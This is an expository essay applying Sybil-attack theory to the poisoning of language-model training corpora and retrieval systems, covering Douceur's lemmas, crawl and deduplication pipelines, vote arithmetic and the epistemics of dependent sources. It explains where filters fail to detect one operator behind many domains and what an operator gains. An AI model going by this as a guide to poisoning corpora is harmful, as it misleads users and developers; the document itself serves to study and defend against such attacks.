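# Sybil attacks as a model for the manipulation of AI training text

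## What a Sybil attack is and how web text becomes training data

In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities to a system and so gains influence that the system's designers meant for many separate parties. For example, a network might store a file on five computers so that the file survives if some of the machines break down or their owners delete it. If each owner has a one-in-ten chance of losing the file, and the five fail independently, the chance of losing every copy is one in 100,000. But if all five computers turn out to belong to one person, a single careless or hostile decision can remove every copy, and the chance of loss is back to one in ten, the same as with one copy.

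Douceur named the problem and supplied most of its vocabulary in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper concerns peer-to-peer systems, in which the participants' machines do the storage and computing that a company's servers would otherwise do. An entity is the real person, organisation or machine that acts. An identity is what the rest of the system sees of an entity, such as an account or a cryptographic key. Redundancy means giving one job to several entities so that no single one can ruin it. Some systems copy a file to several sites to guard against loss, while others split it among several sites so that no one site can leak the whole. Douceur points out that both schemes work only if different identities belong to different entities, and a participant with no physical knowledge of the others can only go by their identities. An honest entity presents one identity, but a dishonest one may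 also present counterfeits, which are called Sybils. Ideally, a system would accept every legitimate identity and no counterfeits, but Douceur proved that this is practically impossible in a large network without a central authority to certify identities.

Douceur thanks a colleague, Brian Zill, for suggesting the term, which refers to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a psychiatric patient with multiple personalities. The practice already had a name, "pseudospoofing", which Detweiler (1993) defined as "misleading people into thinking that an identity is unique when it really isn't". The definition appears in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*, which collects a quarrel from a mailing list whose members wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. Detweiler argued that people defer to what they take for the majority opinion, and that a few posters with many addresses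 could create the appearance of one. This concern is closer to the manipulation of training text than anything in Douceur's paper.

The same pattern appears wherever a system counts participants. Levine, Shields and Margolin's *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists online polls, seller reputations on eBay, and SETI@home, a project that distributed computations to volunteers' machines and could accept a false result if enough of them agreed on it. It also lists companies that raise their customers' standing in PageRank, Google's method of scoring a web page by the links that point to it. In that case, the identities are web pages. The survey also describes a case in which the attack achieves nothing. If fake participants claim to have factored a large number, anyone can check the claim by multiplying the factors. Sybil attacks work where a system relies on agreement because checking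 the answer would take too much work, as it would for most of what people write on the web.

### From web page to model

A language model learns from a very large collection of text, its training corpus, and most of that text comes from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how web text reaches the corpus. The text must be on a page that a crawler visits, survive the page's conversion to plain text, and pass the developer's filters before training starts. The Allen Institute for AI provides the best view of the whole process because its team released the data and code for every stage of a model family. The figures below come from the team's report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

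A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Instead of running their own to collect training text, many developers start from the public archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation whose November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the pages in a slightly smaller crawl came from 40.8 million hosts (full site names, such as blog.example.org), or 33.6 million registered domains (the part that somebody pays for, such as example.org). A domain is the closest thing to an identity in such an archive, but the count does not show how many people and organisations are behind the 33.6 million domains.

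The Olmo team took 104 of these archives, running through the end of 2024 and containing 252.6 billion documents. Many were copies of the same page, captured again in a later crawl. Software first extracted the readable text from each page, removing the layout code. The team then applied simple rules to filter out addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, stock spam phrases, and anything not in English. That removed 84.6 percent of the collection and left 38.8 billion documents.

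Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical texts, is the step most relevant to a comparison with Sybil attacks because it is where a developer avoids counting the same text twice. Ettinger and colleagues did it in three passes. First, they computed a fingerprint of each text and discarded exact copies, which made up 67 percent of their texts. Next, they grouped documents with heavily overlapping wording, such as articles that appear on several domains with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled document in each group. Last, they cut long passages that recurred across the corpus, leaving at least one occurrence of each. About 9.7 billion documents remained.

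They knew this discarded information, because earlier research they cite had found that a text with many duplicates tends to be slightly better than one with few. They planned to remove the web's own repetition and then add repetition where they wanted it in the next step, mixing. Classifiers sorted the documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality. To choose the blend of topics, the team trained many very small models on different blends and used their scores to estimate which blend would work best. Within each topic, they included better documents more often. In one of their examples, the bottom 40 percent of documents are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times each, the maximum they allowed. The quality classifier learned from examples of chat and question-answering text set against ordinary web pages, so a high score means that a document resembles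 a helpful explanation, not that it is true.

The finished mix contained text from 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those originally collected. Web pages supplied 76 percent of the mix's roughly six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and academic papers and computer code supplied most of the rest. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together made up 0.04 percent.

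In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes this mix and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next token. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material. Over a fifth of that was again high-scoring web text, and about 6 percent was questions and answers that the team had generated from Reddit posts, so a forum comment can reach a model in reworded form. After further training on long documents, the model went through instruction tuning, which uses example conversations to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and then two more rounds that reward preferred or correct answers. What a web page contributed to pretraining shows up in a conversation only if it lasts through all these later stages.

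More than one laboratory uses this recipe. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extraction, rule-based cleaning, deduplication and model-based filtering in the same order, applied to Common Crawl data up to October 2025, for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. But many developers release a model without its training data, and they may weight sources in ways that outsiders cannot observe.

The Olmo pipeline checks a page's address against a blocklist. The later steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe for web pages depend on the text's length, language, overlap with other texts, topic and style. None of these later steps checks who wrote a page or whether two pages have the same owner.

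### Training and retrieval

A page can also influence a chatbot's answer without being used for training. In retrieval, the system searches for documents when a user asks a question and adds what it finds to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. The input includes only a handful of these texts, usually with their web addresses, and a page stops affecting answers once the search no longer returns it. Training uses billions of texts, and deleting a page afterwards doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

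The two routes also run at different speeds. When a website owner edits the file that tells crawlers what they may visit, the change can take about a day to affect OpenAI's search results. The web pages in Olmo 3's main corpus stop at December 2024, though the model came out late in 2025. According to OpenAI's guide for website owners, the same file can admit the company's search crawler and block the one that gathers training data, or the reverse. If an owner admits both, OpenAI may use one visit for both purposes. Someone who sees a chatbot repeat a planted claim therefore cannot tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from the model's training data or from a page it had just fetched.

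Retrieval researchers already use the word "Sybil". *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses "sybil group" for a set of passages that one attacker adds to a searchable collection to support the same wrong answer. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from fetched documents.) The word fits fairly well, because a system that fetches five pages that agree is in much the same position as the network with its file on five computers. The similarity is harder to judge for training.

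### The comparison and its doubtful places

Concern about training text grew out of warnings about the manipulation of people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of swarms, which are large numbers of AI agents, each with its own persona, working for one operator. A 2025 preprint sets out the reasoning. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so personas that push one story in many separate communities can create what Schroeder and colleagues call a synthetic consensus. Swarms also weaken collective judgment, because a crowd can beat an expert only if its members judge independently, and a thousand personas with one operator look like a thousand judgments but carry the information of one. This is the loss of redundancy that Douceur described, with opinions in place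 of files. The personas' posts then flood the web, developers collect them, and the next round of training fixes the story in the model's weights. Marcus, one of the co-authors, restates the argument in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* and calls this last step "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language model).

This evidence is thin, and the harms it attributes to swarms are mostly hypothetical. The preprint acknowledges that earlier campaigns to persuade people achieved little: one percent of users saw 70 percent of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, with no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Its account of how models are persuaded goes from a flooded web to altered weights in a few sentences and skips the filtering and deduplication in between. But it clearly states the idea that needs testing, that fabricated agreement can work on a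 model much as it works on a network or a crowd. The comparison is set out part by part below.

| | Peer-to-peer storage | Training on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whoever runs the machines | Whoever controls the pages |
| Identity | A key or a network address | A domain, an account or a byline |
| Admission | Other participants accept the identity | The text survives crawl, filters and deduplication |
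| Vote | One stored copy, or one reported result | The text's pull on the model during training |
| Outcome | The file comes back, or does not | The answer the model gives |

The Sybil model's fit to training text is doubtful in three places. First, nobody promised web authors equal votes. When Detweiler protested in 1993 that many names for one person made a mockery of "one man one vote", Nick Szabo, another member of the list, answered: "Perhaps there are differences between a forum and a voting booth?" Detweiler reprinted the reply without conceding the point. A corpus that counts some pages seven times and others not at all is even less like a vote than a forum is.

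Honest people also repeat each other. Newspapers print the same agency report, students copy the same definition, and an ordinary fact may appear on thousands of pages by unconnected authors. Much of the duplication that the Olmo team removed had innocent causes like these or came from crawling the same site twice.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and no step tallies the sources for and against a claim, so a model may not simply count sources. Ten texts under ten names might influence it more than ten texts under one name, exactly as much, or hardly more than a single good text.

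## Proofs about identity: when one party can pass as many

Douceur reached the impossibility result through four lemmas, short proved statements about a simplified network. They apply to training text only as far as the web resembles that network.

### The model

The network contains correct entities, which follow the rules, and faulty ones, which may do anything their resources allow. Each entity has one connection to a shared medium, and its messages reach all the others within a bounded time. Nobody can block a message or break the cryptography. The model excludes direct cables between machines, because a cable would identify the machine at the other end. In most respects these conditions are easier for the defender than those of a real network. Douceur chose them to strengthen the result, since a defence that fails here will also fail where messages get lost.

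A cryptographic key is a good identity in that anyone can check whether two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nobody can tell from two keys whether one party holds both.

In the proofs, one correct entity must decide which identities to accept. It could learn about strangers from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from identities it has already accepted. Douceur removes the agency and works out how much the entity can learn from the other two sources.

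### Testing identities directly

Two identities can show that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. Suppose the test is a computing task. It has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, or the system will shut out honest participants. If that machine has one unit of computing power, an attacker with 100 units can do the task 100 times over and pass as 100 participants. Lemma 1 states that an entity with ρ times the minimum resources can present ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number. A test that the weakest participant can pass can, at best, limit the attacker to that number.

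Presenting multiple identities quickly uses up a system's safety margin. Douceur's rule is that a system able to tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities if each of them can present g identities. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 correct entities and works as long as no more than 20 percent of its identities are faulty. Without Sybils, it can tolerate 250 faulty entities, since 250 is 20 percent of 1,250. If each attacker can present 100 identities, the network can tolerate two attackers, who supply 200 of 1,200 identities (17 percent), but not three, who supply 300 of 1,300 (23 percent). The rule gives a limit of 0.2 percent of entities, though the exact limit is nearer 0.25 percent because the Sybils also increase the total number of identities. Douceur acknowledges that some systems could accept such a reduction.

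On the web, ρ is very large. A media company with thousands of sites and a person with a free blog publish in the same place, and any entry test hard enough to strain the company would exclude the blogger.

An attacker may also pay less per identity than the price of entry suggests. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyses purchases that can each support several identities. If a purchase costs K and supports m identities, and each identity costs a further c, then g identities cost K × (g/m) + c × g, with g/m rounded up. A defender who assumes that every identity needs its own purchase will expect a cost of g × (K + c). With K at 10, m at 5 and c at 1, a hundred identities cost 300, while the defender expects 1,100. A domain name is a purchase of this kind if the identities are bylines, because one site can carry any number of authors' names.

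Maleki and colleagues also calculate that an attacker needs τN/(1 − τ) Sybils, rounded up, to reach a share τ of the vote against N honest identities. For example, an attacker facing 900 honest identities needs 300 Sybils to get a quarter of the vote. The formula assumes that every accepted identity has one equal vote, which is not true of pages in a training corpus.

An attacker with enough computing power for only 100 identities at a time can still collect more if the tests come one after another. The attacker passes the first test, then reuses the computer to pass the next under a new name. A single faulty entity can therefore present any number of identities to a checker that does not test them all at once (Lemma 2). *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* (2014) describes a practical remedy, which is to make everyone do something resource-intensive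 in a period too short for one attacker to do it repeatedly.

Storage is a partial exception. A checker can give each identity a large, unique file to keep and go on asking for new excerpts from it, so that the disk space never becomes free for another name. The difficulty is that the file must fill most of the participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything else. (Douceur suggests that the file could hold data worth storing.)

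Web pages accumulate over decades, so a publisher who can manage only one site at a time may still leave many behind. This is easier with an archive than in Douceur's network, because a page that a crawler has saved stays in the archive after the owner stops paying for the domain, and nobody goes back to ask for another excerpt.

Developers compare pages to remove duplicates, but they don't always compare pages collected at different times. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl archives. They first deduplicated all the archives together, which removed as much as 90 percent of the text in the oldest ones. To their surprise, models trained on this text did little better than models trained without deduplication. When they looked at one archive from 2013, the tenth they had kept was worse than the nine tenths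 they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each archive separately, so a text that appears in several archives can remain once in each. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about a hundred can do harm. If so, developers have a reason to keep moderately repeated text, regardless of who produced it.

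Lemma 2 requires a simultaneous test, which would make every publisher use some resource at the same moment. The Olmo team compared texts from different years, but comparing texts, even across a whole collection, is not such a test. No developer can impose that test on the author of a page from 2013.

### Letting identities vouch for each other

A network could save work by letting accepted identities vouch for new ones, much as users of the encryption program PGP sign each other's keys. Suppose a newcomer needs q vouchers. Colluders who already hold q accepted identities can vouch for as many invented identities as they like, so they only need to get the first q. Douceur's Lemma 3 gives two ways to do this. If there are at least q colluders, each presents one identity. A smaller group can succeed if its combined resources, in units of the minimum, at least equal q plus the number of colluders.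 For example, 13 units are enough for three colluders who need ten vouchers. By Lemma 1, each can present as many identities as it has whole units. Rounding down loses each of them less than one identity, so the three still have at least ten between them. A chain of vouchers is therefore vulnerable at its start, when the system accepts its first identities.

Links between websites serve as endorsements and affect what the archives contain. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) explains that the foundation ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure that rises as fewer links separate a domain from all the others, and crawls higher-ranked domains more often. (SEOs, or search engine optimisers, are consultants who try to raise a site's rank.) Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, asked on the foundation's mailing list how a crawl gets its starting pages. The engineer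 Sebastian Nagel answered that it samples each registered domain and that the domain's rank determines the sample size.

On that description, the rank counts two domains with the same owner separately, and a link between them counts as much as a link between domains with different owners. But Lemma 3's unlimited growth does not follow, because the rank has no fixed threshold q beyond which a domain's links count as much as any other domain's. Each monthly link graph covers between 94 and 163 million domains, and links among a few obscure sites may hardly change their rank.

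OpenAI once used a rule much closer to the one in the proof. To train GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, collected only pages from Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's score from users' votes. The rule produced 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents. Karma is a net score, so 3 karma doesn't mean that exactly three accounts vouched for a link, but the threshold is low and one person can control several accounts.

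The attackers in Lemma 3 need either numbers or resources. Lemma 4 shows that an attacker with neither can still get many identities accepted if the correct entities do their testing at different times. Say there are 1,000 correct entities and a newcomer needs ten vouchers. The attacker divides the 1,000 into 100 groups of ten and presents a different identity to each group, one group per day. Each group tests its one identity and vouches for it when it passes. After 100 days the attacker has 100 accepted identities, with resources for only one. In general the number is |C|/q, rounded down, where |C| is the number of correct entities and q is the number of vouchers needed. Douceur's lemma doesn't cover more than this, but the attacker in this example could continue, because 100 accepted identities are more than the ten needed to vouch for new ones.

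People who link to a new website don't coordinate their timing either. A publisher who only has time to promote one site at a time can get links for several by promoting them in turn to people who don't consult each other.

Lemma 4 depends on how little the entities in the model know about each other. Douceur left out the fact that machines have locations and messages take time to travel, which Bazzi and Konjevod add in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*. An attacker can delay a reply to seem farther away, but it can't answer a question before the question arrives, so it can't seem nearer. Suppose A and B are honest machines, and an attacker's distance from A is less than half the distance between A and B. Whatever name the attacker uses, it will appear to be more than half that distance from B. Someone who stores a file on five machines that prove to be near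 A and five that prove to be near B therefore knows that the attacker holds at most five of the ten copies.

Bazzi and Konjevod show that accepted identities can safely help admit new ones, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, if there are more measuring points and delays track distance closely enough. Lemma 4 does not hold in their model.

Their method won't work on a saved web page, which has no reply time to measure. But their aim suits a corpus better than Douceur's does, because they look for a minimum number of distinct entities behind a group of identities rather than trying to expose every counterfeit. A developer with fifty pages that make the same claim would learn a good deal from knowing that at least ten unconnected parties wrote them, even without knowing which ten.

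### Whether a laboratory is a central authority

All four lemmas assume no central authority, and a company that builds a training corpus looks very much like one. It alone decides what goes in, and it can drop a domain, limit how often a document appears, or change its rules a week before training starts. No participant in Douceur's network has that power over the others.

But the authority Douceur has in mind vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity, and a party can control admission without knowing whether that is true. A newspaper editor can reject any letter and still not realise that one reader wrote six of them.

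A page's domain is weak evidence of who wrote its text, because many people may write on one domain. Graf and colleagues therefore study comment sections and other public discussion pages, where a crawler that saves the page also saves what outsiders have added.

One party may also own many domains. ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, ensures that each name has only one holder at a time but does not limit a holder to one name. Interisle (2026), a consulting group, reported to ICANN's board that buyers had registered 85 million names in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top. By May 2026, security firms had put 8.5 million of these on blocklists. In the report's case studies, criminal gangs registered hundreds of thousands of names. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) count nearly 24 million domain names used in attacks, of which criminals had registered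 11 million in bulk.

Those names served phishing, malware and scams, and the figures include no estimate of text meant for language models. They do suggest roughly how many identities one entity can hold under a central authority that doesn't limit them. A few hundred thousand names are only about a tenth of one percent of the 401.6 million domain names that existed in mid-2026, according to Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026), but they could easily outnumber the sites that discuss a narrow subject.

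Douceur warned that designers often rely on an authority without noticing it. CFS, an early system for cooperative storage, identified each machine partly by its IP address. This may have made Sybils harder to create, but only because ICANN controlled the allocation of addresses. A change made for unrelated reasons can remove such protection. Douceur's example was a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, the newer form of internet addressing, that would eliminate much of the central allocation CFS relied on.

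A crawl that samples by registered domain relies on domain sellers in a similar way. A discount on new names could weaken its protection against one party posing as many, even if Common Crawl's code stayed the same. GPT-2's training text depended on Reddit karma, which Radford and colleagues treated as a rough sign that users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Any protection against one person voting from many accounts had to come from Reddit's controls.

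Douceur argues that complete protection from Sybil attacks requires an authority. Having one does not guarantee that protection, because the authority still needs a way to identify every publisher. Levine and colleagues point out that Douceur offers no method of ensuring that each entity gets only one certificate, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person.

The part of the result that applies to web text is therefore that entities are hard to count. A developer can't work out the number of independent authors from the number of domains, bylines or accounts, because a rich or patient publisher can have as many of these as it likes. The links between them are little help in showing which are independent.

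Douceur's ideal system accepts every legitimate identity, so an attacker gets in by passing whatever test the weakest honest participant can pass. A developer doesn't have to accept every honest writer's text. The Olmo team left out most of the web documents it started with, and a developer who worried enough about Sybils could restrict a corpus to publishers it already knew, though it would lose most other honest writing. A developer can also use clues that the lemmas leave out, as Bazzi and Konjevod did with message delays. Pages that share a hosting account, a registration date or odd phrasing may well share an owner. These clues are less reliable than the speed of a signal, since unconnected sites often use the same host and a careful owner can avoid leaving a pattern.

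### The reach of a proof

In Douceur's model, no test can admit every honest stranger and stop every Sybil unless three conditions hold: all entities have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of failures in the whole system. The lemmas prove that these conditions are necessary. Douceur also says that no large system can meet them, but this is a judgment about the world, which he introduces with the words "We claim". The judgment is persuasive for the web, where publishers' resources are far from equal. But a defender may have information that the model leaves out, as Bazzi and Konjevod's work illustrates.

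The lemmas contain no probabilities, so they can't show how often attacks happen or succeed. A system may be vulnerable to Sybil attacks for years without suffering one, because nobody would gain enough from attacking it.

The proofs also end at the moment when the system accepts an identity. In a storage network, harm can follow directly, because the accepted identity receives a copy of the file. Other systems give an identity no influence of its own. *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* notes that influence in Bitcoin depends on computing power. An owner who divides the same machines among a hundred names therefore gains no extra influence. A training corpus might resemble either system, depending on whether the number of names behind a claim affects what a model learns.

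## Proofs about counting: when more voices mean more evidence

Suppose thirteen web pages answer the same factual question. Five pages, by five unconnected authors, give answer A. The other eight give answer B, and one operator runs them all on eight domains. All thirteen survive the developer's filters and deduplication and count equally in training. With an example this small, we can calculate how much influence the operator gets and compare it with how much evidence the eight pages provide.

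### From shares of text to answers

Assume that every page gives its answer after the same words, such as "The bridge opened in", and that the model is ideal, meaning that it can learn any set of probabilities for the next token. Pretraining scores a model by cross-entropy. For each token in the corpus, the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. If the model gives B a probability of p and A the remaining 1 − p, its average cost over the thirteen pages is:

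−(8/13) × ln p − (5/13) × ln(1 − p)

Raising p lowers the loss on eight pages and raises it on five. The two effects balance when 8/p equals 5/(1 − p), so the average loss is lowest at p = 8/13, or about 62 percent, where it is 0.67. A model that gave B 99 percent would have an average loss of 1.78, because its loss on the five pages that say A would be so high. The same calculation works for any number of rival answers, and the ideal model gives each one a probability equal to its share of the text.

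The chatbot's answer also depends on how it uses the probabilities to pick tokens. If it picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, it answers B in 62 percent of conversations, but if it always picks the most likely token, it answers B every time. Training a chatbot and then always picking the most likely token amounts to a plurality vote, in which the answer with the most pages wins even if fewer than half the pages support it.

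The difference matters to an operator deciding how many pages to publish. In the plurality vote, the sixth page is enough for B to win, and the last two change nothing. When the chatbot picks at random, every page helps, but each helps less than the one before. A ninth page would raise B's share by 2.7 percentage points, while the hundredth would raise it by about 0.05.

The shares depend on how the developer weights the text. If the developer rated the five A pages highly and repeated each seven times, as the Olmo recipe allows, A would lead 35 to 8. The ideal model's answer also depends on all the text that comes before it. If the operator's pages had a distinctive style, the model would learn to answer B in that style and A elsewhere, and its reply to a user would depend on which pages the question resembled. Real models may depart from the shares in other ways. But the calculation does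 not depend on whether a claim is true or who owns a page, so the ideal model would give the same probabilities if eight strangers had written the eight pages.

### The same pages as evidence

Working out which answer is probably true requires a different calculation. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, one of them is true, and each independent source is right 60 percent of the time. A source is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to say B if B is true as if A is true, so each independent source multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 1.5.

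If all thirteen pages were independent, eight sources would favour B and five would favour A. Five on each side cancel out, which leaves odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1 for B. But one operator runs all eight pages that favour B. Counting that operator once leaves five sources against one, and the odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1 for A. B's probability drops from 77 percent to 16 percent, though the text of the pages is the same. The ideal model's 62 percent matches neither figure.

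Counting the operator even once may give it too much weight, because this assumes that the operator honestly tried to find the answer. If the operator would have published B regardless of the truth, the eight pages provide no evidence, and the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, in favor of A.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why large majorities deserve trust. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of a jury of 13 is right 77 percent of the time, and the majority of a jury of 101 about 98 percent.

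Now suppose one juror casts eight of the thirteen votes and five others cast one each. The juror with eight votes decides every verdict, so the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. If the court noticed, counted the eight votes as one and tossed a coin to break ties, it would be right 68 percent of the time.

Separate owners do not guarantee independence either. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) cites a 2004 result by Dietrich and List about jurors who all rely on the same body of evidence. Adding jurors no longer brings the verdict close to certainty, because misleading evidence can lead even the most competent juror to the wrong answer. If the five unconnected authors who say A had all looked it up in the same encyclopedia, a search for Sybils would find nothing wrong with their pages, but together they would deserve only about one vote, and the odds between A and B would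 be even.

### Whether a repeater counts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot follow their arguments. The novice might count how many other experts take each side, but Goldman gives two cases in which extra believers add no evidence. In the first, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. The second is a rumour, which is no more credible from a fourth person than from the first if all four accepted it uncritically.

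A short calculation supports these examples. Suppose that X makes a claim and Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the chance that Y would agree if it were true, divided by the chance that Y would agree if it were false. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees with X 80 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The operator's second page is one too, since it contains B whenever the first page does.

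When Y agrees with a claim X has made, Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This can be the case if Y saw the event separately, ran another experiment, or started from X's opinion, looked for reasons to reject it and found none. A small group of people who think for themselves can therefore outweigh a large group who don't. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

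The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts influence each other may treat them as independent. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often share influences. Whether to assume independence by default matters even more for web text, where a developer usually knows nothing about what influenced a page.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle that dependent opinions never add evidence. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption, that his examples are unconvincing, and that the principle's failure also affects what people should make of rumours. The arithmetic is hard to fault, since multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, but it is much less clear how often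 a real follower's likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Lackey pressed this point in 2013, in an argument that Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and answers. In Barnett's version, you are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, Beth and Chad have the other, and you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems obvious that Chad's answer shouldn't count, but Lackey argues that this depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer first, his agreement is worth something. It is also worth something if he checked nothing but had good reason to think Beth reliable, because you have then learned that someone else trusts her. If Chad would have copied anyone, Lackey agrees that the copy is worthless, but attributes this to his irrationality. On this view, we don't need a general rule against dependent opinions.

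Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one person, Dawn, uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When the millions say male and Dawn says female, the millions deserve no more weight than Dawn, even if each of them discovered the method alone. They count as one because anyone who knew the method could have predicted that they would agree. Barnett proposes a general test, that an opinion adds nothing if one could already be certain of it from the opinions known before hearing it.

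Predictability explains Lackey's cases well. If Chad sometimes corrects a stolen answer, nobody can be sure in advance that Chad and Beth will agree, so their agreement is informative. But Barnett gives another case, which shows that an answer can be uncertain in advance and still add no evidence about the question. Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can predict Chad's answer for certain, but it adds nothing to Beth's except information about the die roll. The same is true of an operator's copies when software inserts random errors into some of them.

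Honest repetition on the web often resembles the checked copy. An editor may drop an agency story that looks wrong, or a teacher may leave a doubtful definition out of a handout. In Barnett's example, Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes. If he never rejects a correct answer, he always agrees when Beth is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong. His agreement is therefore twice as likely when Beth is right, which makes his copy better evidence than the opinion of an independent source who is right 60 percent of the time.

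Weaker checks also add evidence, as long as different people catch different mistakes. Suppose the eight B pages were one original and seven honest repeaters. The table gives the odds under several assumptions about those pages, with the five independent A pages unchanged.

| What lies behind the eight B pages | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| Eight independent sources | 3.4 to 1 for B |
| One source and seven repeaters, each of whom catches a quarter of errors | 1.5 to 1 for B |
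| One source and seven repeaters, each of whom catches a tenth of errors | 2.4 to 1 for A |
| One operator, as reliable as any other source | 5.1 to 1 for A |
| One operator who would publish B regardless of the truth | 7.6 to 1 for A |

The break-even point is a catch rate of about one error in five. The repeater rows somewhat overstate the case for B, because people who checked the claim and decided not to repeat it leave no page. The corpus holds the same thirteen answers in every row, so the ideal model always gives B 62 percent. Deleting all repetition would not give a developer the right odds either, because it would treat the careful repeaters in the second row the same as the operator in the last.

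### Scoring and voting when identities are free

An aggregation rule is any way of turning many reports into one answer. A rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by adding false identities. Two groups of theorems show how much a system's designers must give up to have such a rule.

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied rules that compute each participant's reputation from a trust graph, a network of who vouches for or links to whom. They proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, except trivial rules that give everyone the same score. Traupman, discussing this theorem, explains that a rule is symmetric if relabeling the participants leaves their scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of links matters. PageRank in its basic form is symmetric.

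Tang (2008) sketches the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*. In a network of four participants, number 4 has the highest score and number 1 wants to raise its own. Number 1 creates three Sybils to play numbers 2, 3 and 4, and gives them links that mirror the real ones, with number 1 belonging to both halves. The rule depends only on the pattern of links, which is the same in both halves, so the Sybil playing number 4 must get the same score as the real number 4. Either that score is higher than number 1's, and the attacker now owns a higher-scoring identity, or number 1 has caught up with number 4. The attacker gains in both cases, without having to persuade any honest participant to link to a Sybil.

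Harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl uses to rank domains, also depends only on the pattern of links, so the theorem covers it. The attack in the proof would be very expensive in this case, because the attacker would need copies of nearly all of at least 94 million domains. The theorem assumes that identities cost nothing and shows only that some attack must exist, not that a cheap one does.

A rule escapes the theorem if it starts from a participant the system already trusts, because that participant is in one half of the doubled network and not the other. One such rule scores participants by their distance from the trusted one. If a chain of links can reach the Sybils only through the attacker, no Sybil can be nearer than the attacker. Another is max-flow, which treats links as pipes of limited width and scores a participant by how much trust can flow to it from the trusted one. All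 the trust that reaches the attacker or the Sybils must cross attack edges, the links from honest participants to the attacker's identities, so wide pipes among the Sybils don't increase the total.

Max-flow limits each Sybil's score but not their total, which is a weakness when the scores are used to build a corpus. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that Cheng and Friedman's definition applies to one identity at a time. Under max-flow, no Sybil can beat the attacker's own score, but every Sybil may equal it. If the attack edges can carry 3 units of trust, the attacker scores 3, and so can each of 100 Sybils behind it, so the Sybils' scores can total 300. This doesn't help an attacker who wants a single site at the top of a ranking, but an operator who wants as much text as possible in a training corpus gains a hundredfold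 if the developer scores every site separately and includes text in proportion to the scores.

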